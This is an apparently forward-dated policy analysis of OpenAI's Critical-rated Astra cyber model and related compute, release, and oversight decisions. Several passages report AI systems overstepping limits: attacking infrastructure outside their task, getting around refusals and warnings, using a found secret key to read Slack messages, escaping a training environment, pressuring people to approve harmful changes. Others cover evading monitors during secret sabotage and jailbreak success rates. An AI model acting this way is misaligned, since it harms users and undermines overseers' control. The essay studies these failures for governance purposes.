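Researchers can't avoid the monitoring requirement by switching from Astra to Sol, because it covers both. They could use a model below Sol, but it would often be less useful. The requirement is therefore less likely to push work from one capable model to another than a rule about Astra alone. Monitoring also continues for as long as the work does, whereas moving a job to a safer environment delays it only until the move is complete.

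The Astra rule created a queue because staff had to adapt each workload before it could run again. Putting safety and alignment work first was a good decision, since the rule could otherwise have delayed the research OpenAI needed to understand the model while capability research continued on other models. But "safety work" is a loose label, because some of it, such as testing whether Astra refuses harmful requests, also brings the launch closer. OpenAI hasn't published how many GPUs each kind of work received in the new environments or how long it was delayed.

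GPU figures also leave out the time of engineers, who are harder to reassign than chips. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint so that engineers could work on securing its systems. The pause probably disrupted the company more than the small fall in RL allocation suggests, and the engineers' time went into protection rather than other models.

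### Targeted rules and limits on total computing power

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* pointed out that restricting one model may shift computing power to other research instead of slowing AI development overall. Whether this is a problem depends on the restriction's purpose.

OpenAI's rule was meant to make work on Astra secure. Researchers' work on other models didn't undermine that purpose, provided those models were less dangerous or had adequate protections. The Hugging Face incident shows why that condition matters, because OpenAI had underestimated the research model that did most of the damage. Moving GPUs from a closely guarded model to a poorly understood one could increase the risk.

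Substitution is a much bigger problem if the restriction is meant to gain time before more capable models arrive. Researchers can develop a new training method on a Sol-class model and later use it on Astra's successor. The company might then build its next dangerous model almost as soon as it would have without the restriction.

The case for targeted rules is that a good restriction should redirect research. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan discuss an open letter in which more than 1,300 employees of US AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, worry that a general slowdown would delay benefits such as new medicines. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a follow-up they wrote with colleagues, suggests defining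 thresholds at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

Fist and colleagues aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm, and their proposal addresses AI that automates research, not cyber capability. But it makes an important improvement on the Astra rule by specifying where the resources should go. OpenAI restricted Astra and gave safety work priority in the new environments, but it announced no limit on what researchers could do with the GPUs they could no longer use for Astra. The company seems to recognize this gap, since it wrote that debates about the pace of AI should also consider how best to use computing power that falls under new controls.

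Broader limits are meant to pace AI development, which AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a country or internationally. A rule about one existing model does little to achieve this, because the company can still work on its next one. A limit on total computing power would be harder to get around, because a GPU moved from one project to another would still count toward the limit.

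Such a limit might set a company back less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that each step up in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power, so a company that gave up a large share would lose less ground than people expect. OpenAI's computing power grew 9.5-fold in about three years, which is a little more than three doublings. Halving it would therefore take the company back roughly one year, though it would keep everything it had learned since.

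Losing a year's growth in computing power is still a serious setback in a competitive industry. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that limits on US companies would reduce their lead but not necessarily eliminate it. That conclusion depends on how much a slower American industry would also slow Chinese developers, which nobody has tested.

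ChinaTalk doesn't count longer delays before public release as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company. A delay may even speed up research, because the company can use some of the GPUs that would otherwise serve customers. Customers use a lot of computing power, and demand for Astra forced OpenAI to stop accepting new $200 subscriptions.

The main weakness of a limit on total computing power is that it treats all uses alike. It would restrict safety research and customer services along with the training of more capable models. It would also give companies a reason to do less monitoring, since every GPU used for monitoring would count against the limit. Regulators could exempt monitoring and safety work, but companies would then want to classify as much of their research as possible under those headings.

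*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a tension in the views of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but also that confidence in safety has to limit the scaling of AI. He hopes voluntary slowdowns become common until developers agree on shared standards. These positions are compatible if companies slow the most dangerous training and keep building defences with the models they have. A strict limit on all computing power would make it harder to build those defences.

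A better compromise might be to limit large RL runs on every model above a certain capability, without restricting customer services, monitoring or safety research. The events of July give this idea some support. RL computing power fell sharply when OpenAI shut down a service that many models shared, whereas the total hardly changed after the Astra rule. The comparison is imperfect, because the shutdown was an emergency measure and some of the GPUs may have gone to work outside the data, but it suggests that a restriction slows research more when researchers can't avoid it by switching to another model.

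Even a rule that slowed all of OpenAI's research would leave its competitors free to carry on. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the company's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, argued that every week one company holds back gives its rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. This is a strong argument for industry-wide rules but a weaker one against the Astra rule, which, regardless of what Meta was doing, made one dangerous model harder to steal and less likely to escape.

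### Anthropic's delay to pretraining

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said that no particular incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

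OpenAI restricted an existing model because of test results, whereas Anthropic postponed pretraining a new model, so it had no cyber scores for that model. Anthropic's approach has the advantage of taking effect before the new capabilities exist. A delay to pretraining is also harder to make up for with other work, because later training builds on the abilities a model gains in pretraining. Researchers can improve an older model in the meantime, but they can't do RL on the new base model until it has been pretrained.

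UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged smaller-scale research was continuing inside Anthropic and would offset some, but by no means all, of the delay. OpenAI described the same effect in September, but Anthropic's reported account includes no figures for it.

Anthropic has been more specific about its staff. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from its RL, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Moving people off capabilities work is a good way to limit substitution, because GPUs are much less useful without researchers to plan the experiments.

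A six-week delay matters because, as Amodei noted, leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WSOC-TV. If so, a complete six-week halt would now prevent about as much progress as a 12-week halt would have then. With smaller experiments continuing, less progress is actually lost.

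Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced the delay, but they can't confirm the original schedule. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, noted that nobody outside the company had seen the November date and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. The post also found earlier evidence of the delay in a document filed on 26 October, before Anthropic's shares went on sale, in which the company told investors that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for "more than a month" to better protect its weights. False statements in such documents carry legal risks, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. The filing doesn't show how much the delay slowed research.

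Anthropic also adopted a rule that a new frontier model can't help with capability research until 14 days after its training ends, according to Tech Trenches. Until then, staff can use it only for work on safety, security and alignment. Researchers can presumably keep using the previous model, so they lose only two weeks of the new model's extra help. That makes the rule mild, but the extra help will become more valuable if AI takes over more of the research.

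## What must be shown before release

Restrictions on training and internal use give a company time, but someone must still decide whether to release the model. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced both that Astra was capable enough to count as Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. These conclusions are compatible because OpenAI's release rule concerns the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

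### Why a Critical finding did not bar release

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may deploy a model rated High or Critical once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For Critical models, this requirement also applies during development.

This is a defensible rule. The risk from misuse is roughly a product of three things:

chance of severe harm = chance that someone attempts a serious attack × chance that they get past the safeguards × chance that the model's help is then enough

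A more capable model raises the chance that an attacker who gets past the safeguards will succeed. Suppose that chance rises from 2% to 20%. If the new safeguards let through only a tenth as many attackers, the overall risk stays the same. A company can therefore release a much more capable model without increasing the overall risk, but only if its safeguards improve at least as fast as the model does. If a successful attack would also do more damage, the safeguards have to improve faster.

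The word "sufficiently" is the weak point. OpenAI gives no figure for how much risk may remain, so it is hard to say in advance what result would oblige the company's leaders to hold a model back. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections.

### The Safeguards Report

The SAG bases its recommendation on a Safeguards Report, which describes the protections and assesses how well they work. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company planned to make these reports public. For Astra, OpenAI published a summary in the system card and withheld details that could help attackers. Withholding them is reasonable, but outsiders can then check only part of the argument.

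The report covers both misuse by malicious people and unauthorized action by the model, which need different protections. Refusing harmful requests and banning accounts can stop a criminal but would have done little about the Hugging Face incident, which involved no criminal.

To assess misuse, OpenAI considered whole campaigns as well as single requests, because an attacker can split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps and spread them over several accounts. It examined three catastrophes: an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. For each, it asked how much expertise, time and money Astra would save the attacker. To assess unauthorized action, it considered whether Astra itself might gain substantial access without permission, evade security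 controls or attack a live outside system.

### Evidence on misuse

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. On a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests (95% confidence interval about 88% to 94%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (about 54% to 64%), so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. OpenAI ran this test without the filters that protect the public product, so it measures only the models' own refusals.

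The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the prompts with attacker models that it had told to break earlier models, so Sol was likely to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to create training data, which makes the test a fairer check on Astra. Of the five categories tested, Astra did worst on cybersecurity, while it refused 97% to 98% of the biology jailbreaks. This is concerning because cybersecurity is the area where Astra is most dangerous, although the cyber prompts may have been harder.

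A refusal rate of 91.5% wouldn't be enough by itself. If an attacker tried ten different jailbreaks and each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Suppose filters then caught 90% of the attacks that got past the model. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to about 8%, but after 100 attempts it would be back to 57%. Layers of protection mainly give the company time to notice a persistent attacker. OpenAI therefore tracks behaviour across conversations and can restrict or ban an account. For accounts that seem risky, it switches Astra to a stricter setting that refuses most requests useful to both attackers and defenders.

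Most of the published improvement is in Astra's refusals. One filter, a separate model that reads conversations and blocks harmful answers, performed about as well in OpenAI's tests as it had for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks automatically. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, or 1,000 chips running for more than eight days. Jailbreaks that people had reported earlier produced no qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, but the search found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and was still testing these when it released the model.

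Nearly all of this evidence compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison shows progress, but Sol was only a High model, so Astra could be safer than Sol and still not be safe enough. Astra let through about a fifth as many jailbreaks as Sol did, but on Sandbox Bench it broke ten targets and Sol broke one. The two tests measure different things, so dividing one result by the other would be meaningless, but together they show how a model's refusals can improve a great deal and still fall behind its abilities.

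### Evidence on unauthorized actions

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test around the behaviour that had caused it. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second answer to each in the surrounding infrastructure, which the model had no permission to enter. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get the planted answers in 56% of tests, run in a simulated environment with safeguards that recorded its behaviour but didn't block it. Astra never tried to get them, and it solved 1.3% of the tasks legitimately.

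OpenAI said it had not trained Astra on copies of this situation, although it had penalized cheating in other tasks. If so, Astra had learned something more general than how to pass this test. But the test had only two decoys, and Astra often wrote about whether the tasks were deliberately impossible, so it may have suspected that something was unusual. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning was justified, because testers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had seen Astra attack forbidden targets in a different simulation.

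The table shows OpenAI's main results on unauthorized behaviour, taken from the launch version of the system card. The models ran at their highest reasoning effort in the first three tests.

| Test | What counted as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decoys** | Attacking infrastructure outside the task | 55.4% | 0% |
| **Blocked commands** | Trying to get around a refusal by a safety reviewer, itself a model | 5% | 0% |
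| **Warnings** | Trying to get around an error or policy message | 64% | 19% |
| **Office tasks** | Causing harm the user did not intend, with the usual instructions on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| **Simulated internal tasks** | Behaviour rated severity 3 or higher | 73 of 54,218 | 34 of 54,218 |

Astra did better every time, but it still tried to get around about one warning in five, mostly warnings about minor matters. In the office tests, the gap was much larger without the instructions about asking permission, at 18.8% against 3.4%. Since customers get the instructions by default, the smaller gap better reflects what they will notice.

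The last row comes from the most realistic test. OpenAI took past tasks its staff had given Codex, its programming agent, and had both models continue from the same point while another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated both models' actions. Severity 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user probably wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

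Astra received 53% fewer of these flags. If the flags are independent of each other, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so there is little doubt that Astra did better, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain. Flags were rare, at one per 1,600 tasks, but that rate would still produce about 630 flags in a million tasks. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages. This looks more like excessive eagerness than a plan to do harm, but eagerness can also be dangerous in a model that can break into well-defended systems.

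### Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and less likely to reveal misbehaviour, and it has more control over what it writes. When testers told it to carry out sabotage secretly, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. Monitors that can see a model's actions as well as its reasoning do much better, and OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text. Astra is therefore probably hardest to monitor on harmful tasks that it can do without much written reasoning.

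This weakens some of the other evidence, because the monitor in the simulation of internal tasks relied partly on the models' written reasoning. Astra might have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less or because the monitor missed more. If the two models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor would have been only 47% (34/73) as likely to catch Astra, catching, for example, 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but 42% of Astra's. A difference that large seems unlikely, since deleting data is visible whatever the model writes about it, but a smaller one could explain part of the improvement. The decoy test is stronger evidence because it counted attacks on the decoys.

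OpenAI released Astra anyway because it treats the model's good behaviour as the main protection and monitoring as an extra one. This reasoning is partly circular because the company relies partly on monitoring to find out whether the model behaves well. Astra also wrote in its reasoning that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can't account for suspicions that the model didn't write down.

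OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it hasn't published the limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI proposed in November to base the first shared limit on monitoring, citing its finding that monitoring gets harder as models improve. If such a rule had existed in September, it could have made Astra's release much harder to justify.

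### Staged access

OpenAI released one model with several levels of access. The public version has the full set of safeguards, which block large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and attempts to build complex attacks. At launch, a small group of alpha testers got access for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak Blue, part of a program for people and organizations whose identity and purpose it has checked.

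The share of cyber tasks Astra completes depends heavily on the level of access. Security researchers often write a proof of concept, a small exploit that shows a flaw is real. According to OpenAI, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For red-teaming, it completed 7.4% and 76.9%, respectively. Some limits remained even with Daybreak Blue, under which Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced cyber requests. OpenAI's Daybreak program also has a Red branch, which these results do not cover.

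These figures also show that the dangerous ability is still there, behind an identity check. Someone who took over an approved account would get most of what the safeguards withhold from the public. OpenAI lists account takeover as a threat and requires individuals to turn on stronger account security before using Daybreak Blue. OpenAI also limits access from high-risk countries and organizations. This is still better than one setting for everybody, which would either leave defenders without a very useful tool or give it to attackers as well.

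Staging also lets the company widen access gradually and correct some of its mistakes. Raj notes that OpenAI already had systems for taking public models offline, but the company can't take back an exploit that a customer has built. A model's uses can also grow quickly after release. By 29 September, OpenAI had added a section to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents powered by the model. An always-on agent has more opportunities to overreach than one that answers a single request, so a release decision should cover the product as well as the model.

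### The cost of stopping legitimate work

Astra's public version also has a monitor for unauthorized actions, similar to the one OpenAI uses internally. It can pause or end a task, and OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including long-running tasks and work unrelated to security. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review what happened and continue. For businesses that connect their own software to Astra through OpenAI's API, the task stops.

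OpenAI gave no rate for these mistakes when it announced the safeguards, but they could easily outnumber the correct stops. The simulation found 630 serious problems in a million tasks. If the monitor caught all of them and wrongly stopped just 0.5% of the other tasks, it would stop about 5,000 harmless tasks, and nearly nine in ten stops would be mistakes. A mistaken stop at 2 a.m. would be a real problem for someone running a job overnight, but such mistakes may still be acceptable if one of the 630 serious problems could turn into a break-in.

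The monitor uses a significant amount of computing power and still doesn't provide complete protection. It runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor responds. For some API requests, it can raise an alert but can't pause the task, because nothing links the requests into one conversation.

The misuse safeguards also hinder legitimate defenders. If a volunteer who maintains a widely used program hasn't joined Daybreak, Astra will usually refuse to confirm whether a reported flaw is exploitable. A skilled attacker may have other tools for this, and if so, the refusal hurts only the defender. OpenAI said it expected more of this friction at launch than it ultimately wants. It was right to start with strict safeguards, because it can loosen them later but can't undo a serious attack.

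### Other release decisions

Anthropic was more cautious when it released Claude Mythos Preview in April, letting only a limited group use the model. OpenAI relied mainly on making Astra's safeguards harder to bypass. Restricting access is safer if the safeguards are unreliable, because people without access can't jailbreak the model. But most defenders can't use it either, and the company has to choose who deserves protection first.

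Google also limited initial access to Gemini 4 Argon, which it announced on 30 September. Companies sometimes limit access because they are short of computing power or want to find faults before serving more customers, so a limited launch isn't by itself evidence of a cyber concern.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. This was a failure of alignment, not the crossing of a cyber threshold. Astra had already crossed the highest cyber threshold, and OpenAI was still offering it to customers.

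The two cases fit a rule based on remaining risk. A very capable model can pass if OpenAI believes that it behaves well and its safeguards work, and its successor can fail because it behaves worse. OpenAI has promised to slow or stop the deployment of systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that it means this. However, the timing may also have influenced OpenAI's decision. The Journal's report came eight days after another OpenAI model had escaped its training environment, when a second embarrassing incident would have been especially damaging.

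### Safety cases and reviews at every stage

A company that decides not to release a finished model has already taken most of the risks of training and testing it. OpenAI's proposals from September onward would require more of the evidence earlier. The main tool is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats as an argument about whether a system is safe enough to deploy. The guidelines OpenAI proposed in September extend safety cases to reinforcement learning (RL) runs.

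凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reported that OpenAI wants several senior people to review each case, including the head or vice president of the research group, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them could veto the training run. This is stricter than the procedure for releasing a model, in which the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises and one executive can decide.

Suppose each of three reviewers has an independent 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw and would veto the run after noticing it. The chance that at least one stops the run is 1 − 0.4^3, or about 94%. If two of them had to agree, the chance would be only 65%. Real reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so they will often miss the same flaws. Even so, a veto gives a single reviewer who objects more power than a vote would.

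The managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Teams would also have to be able to trace every use of a model that turned out to be misaligned, because developers use models to produce training data and grade other models. A misaligned model can therefore affect its successors even if it is never released.

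The reviews that OpenAI described in November differ by stage. During research, they focus on containment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Before wider internal use, Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation and then go through an initial period of restricted use. Before external release, OpenAI adds protection against misuse by customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reported that the company now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and expects this to slow its releases.

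Under this system, much of the evidence about unauthorized action should exist long before the launch, so reviewers can concentrate on the risks from customers in the final review. Stopping a training run early is also easier than withholding a finished model, because a company that has paid for a model and promised it to customers will be strongly tempted to interpret "sufficiently" loosely.

Early evidence can go out of date. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its own written reasoning increased during RL training, which had not happened with earlier models. A safety case that relied on reading the model's reasoning might have been sound when the run began and much weaker by the end. Reviewers would need to reassess the safety case during the run, and a veto would need to remain equally easy to use throughout.

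## Who checks that the rules were followed

OpenAI wrote the thresholds for Astra, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and approved the release. Anyone who wants to know whether it followed its rules has to rely on people inside the company or find an outsider who saw the evidence.

### Checks inside OpenAI

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises OpenAI's leaders, who can act without it, though the board can reverse their decisions. The SAG's membership rules weaken it further. Members serve one-year terms, and OpenAI's leaders decide whether to reappoint them. The leaders also appoint the chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. They could drop a member who keeps objecting to launches when the term ends, without ever overruling an objection in writing. There is no public sign that this has happened, but outsiders probably wouldn't know if it had.

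The board's Safety and Security Committee is a better check because its members don't report to the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand reports from leadership. But OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after announcing that the model was Critical, which left the committee little time to review the decision unless it had seen the evidence earlier.

In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG. The 2025 framework was firmer about deployments, making the SAG responsible for reviewing every one the framework covers. The newer wording may only mean that small steps don't need the group's attention, but an auditor would still want a list of the decisions the group didn't review.

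OpenAI's employees can do some of the checking. The company promises to document the SAG's decisions and reasons, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for very sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected breaches, which the company promises to track and investigate. An employee who worked on Astra could compare the summary with what happened, which no outsider can do.

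The framework makes most outside review optional. The SAG may ask independent experts for an opinion, and OpenAI will use outside testers if it thinks a launch warrants it and good testers are available. The security controls for High models are stricter and include regular third-party audits. OpenAI says it will publish a summary of the main results. An investigator could sensibly start with these audits, because OpenAI should already have them.

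### Whether OpenAI had to halt work on Astra

Under the framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified standards for that level. The company expected to update the framework before it had such a model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published an update in time. The April 2025 version of its framework still applied when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. On 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices, and there was no sign of a replacement by late November. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by April 2026. It may have done one and changed nothing, since it had promised only to review the text and "potentially" update it.

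The best argument that OpenAI complied is that the clause requires the standards to be "specified" but doesn't say that the company must publish them or put them in the framework. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had defined stronger security requirements, and on 1 September it set out what safeguards against misuse and unauthorized action must achieve for a model like Astra. If the halt applies only after a formal finding, OpenAI already had its standards by then and had no reason to stop. The sentence about updating the framework stated an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment. OpenAI also paused any Astra work that fell short of the new requirements and held back its largest reinforcement learning (RL) run, so it did part of what a halt would have done.

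The argument against OpenAI is that these weren't really standards. The September post mostly gives goals, where a reader would expect a Critical standard as detailed as the framework's pages on High models. It doesn't say how often a safeguard may fail before OpenAI considers it inadequate, so it would be hard for any safeguard to fall short of the standard.

A model can also reach a threshold before anyone confirms it. The framework requires safeguards when a model under development "reaches" Critical, and Astra could probably do much of what OpenAI's experts later saw before they finished their assessments. Some Astra training and evaluation continued in August, when the company had only "started implementing" its new requirements. OpenAI restarted the large RL run for a future version of Astra on 28 August, four days before it announced the finding. If a model "reaches" Critical when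 it gains the capability, rather than when OpenAI confirms it, then OpenAI was probably developing a Critical model for weeks without a finished standard. Axios reported on 7 August that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

OpenAI probably complied with the halt clause as written, mainly because the clause is easy to satisfy. An internal document from before 1 September that specified standards for Critical models would nearly settle the question. The missing update is harder to defend. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had already pointed out that the company hadn't specified its responses to Critical models. OpenAI had more than 16 months to fix this. Instead, it wrote the new rules in a hurry and published them in blog posts, which makes it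 harder to hold the company to them when it builds its next model.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without all the safeguards its framework required. The dispute concerns the safeguards against misalignment that the framework requires before large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction.

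The framework's wording favours The Midas Project. The requirement has no condition about autonomy. The words OpenAI relied on are in the next column of the table, which explains the risk. There, OpenAI warns that a model able to get past sandboxing or monitoring could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. OpenAI argues that the safeguards exist to prevent this, so a model without autonomy doesn't need them. That plausibly explains why OpenAI wrote the rule, but if the company wanted a condition, it could have put one in the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also treated a cyber rating as enough to trigger the safeguards.

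Another passage supports the complaint, though less clearly. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High or Critical in any area, so GPT-5.3-Codex would seem to need one regardless of its autonomy. But that column is headed "Potential response", and OpenAI could argue that the entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy.

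The rule is better read alongside an appendix that lists several arguments a developer can use to show that a misaligned model is unlikely to cause severe harm. One is that the model can't act autonomously, which tests of long-range autonomy can support. On this reading, the rule still covers a model without autonomy, but OpenAI can satisfy the rule by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

On OpenAI's reading, the company can go without the safeguards until somebody finds that the model is autonomous, whereas on the appendix's reading it needs evidence that the model isn't autonomous before staff use it widely. The appendix's reading fits better with how OpenAI handled the rest of the case, since the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it couldn't rule that level out.

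The Midas Project's case is also incomplete. The disputed rule concerns large-scale internal use, so releasing the model to the public doesn't by itself break it. Proving a breach would require knowing how widely OpenAI's staff used the model, which usage logs would show, and what evidence about its autonomy the company had at the time, which would include the results of autonomy tests.

OpenAI could have ended the argument by rewriting one line of the framework, but the same wording still applied when Astra arrived.

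### Tests by government institutes

Government testers can check whether a model behaves as its developer claims. On 7 August, OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" and some AI safety organizations to test Astra's capabilities. It didn't name them, set a date or say the release would wait for their results.

The UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test unreleased models by agreement with developers. They can measure what a model does in their own simulations, but these tests are not audits of the company. For example, a test of Astra can't show whether staff paused the right jobs in August or whether the SAG reviewed the evidence.

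The UK institute reported its results on Astra on 28 September, according to The Next Web. It had tested a pre-release version in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

These results seem to contradict OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra was much better than Sol at staying within its task. Both could be right, because the UK figure counts completed attacks, which depend on how often a model tries to attack and how often it succeeds. As an invented example, suppose Sol tried in 42% of runs and succeeded in 15% of those attempts, while Astra tried in 36.5% and succeeded in 80%. Sol would complete an attack in 6.3% of all runs and Astra in 29.2%, even though Astra tried slightly less often. The number of attempts would show whether something like this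 happened.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If the institute ran both models equally often, it must have run each at least 48 times to get both percentages. With 48 runs each, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol three, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be roughly 8 to 37 percentage points, assuming the runs were independent.

Because the classifiers were off, the test is weak evidence of what ordinary customers will experience. It is more relevant to research, where testers often switch such protections off. It also shows why outside testers are useful. Developers tend to look for failures they already know about, and OpenAI had built its decoy test around the Hugging Face incident. Astra passed that test, then failed in a scenario someone else had designed. The UK institute had also found that Anthropic's Mythos model tried to pressure people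 into approving harmful changes to a software project, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

The institute's report came 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. If OpenAI already had the results on 3 September, its leaders decided that the remaining safeguards were enough. Otherwise, they made the decision without some of the best outside evidence. Knowing when the institute sent OpenAI its findings would settle which of these happened.

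### What the law lets outsiders see

Laws and voluntary agreements differ a great deal in how much access they give. The table shows their status in late November 2026.

| Rule | Status | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 53** | In force since January 2026 | The public gets a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; the state also gets reports of serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use |
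| **New York's RAISE Act** | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours |
| **EU AI Act** | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Regulators can demand documents and evaluate models themselves |
| **EU code of practice** | Voluntary way to meet the Act's requirements | Regulators get detailed safety documents; the public gets summaries |
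| **White House accord** | Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026; voluntary | Depends on what the companies give their auditors and what the auditors publish |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and each violation can cost them up to $1 million. But each company writes its own framework. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework for this law rather than its Preparedness Framework.

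The choice matters for the Astra case. The two documents describe the most dangerous level of cyber capability in almost the same words, but the newer one calls it Tier 3 and has no instruction to halt. It says OpenAI won't deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high, and it covers internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI may therefore not have broken SB 53 even if it broke the older document's halt clause, although a misleading statement about how it managed the risk could still be illegal. The newer framework is broader in one respect, because it covers single incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, which is far below the Preparedness Framework's bar for severe harm.

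SB 53 also would not have required developers to report much of what happened that summer. Developers must report, among other incidents, a loss of control that causes death or injury. The Hugging Face breach caused neither, so it may not have counted. The law doesn't require developers to report a preliminary flag, and OpenAI told the public about Astra voluntarily.

In September, the Midas Project made a second complaint, which said OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). This complaint is easier to check than the February one because it doesn't depend on internal records. In the Frontier Governance Framework, the second of three tiers for loss of control includes models that can reliably evade detection, even when a monitor reads their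 reasoning. Astra often evaded such a monitor when testers told it to, so the missing assessment would be useful for learning which tier OpenAI thinks Astra belongs in.

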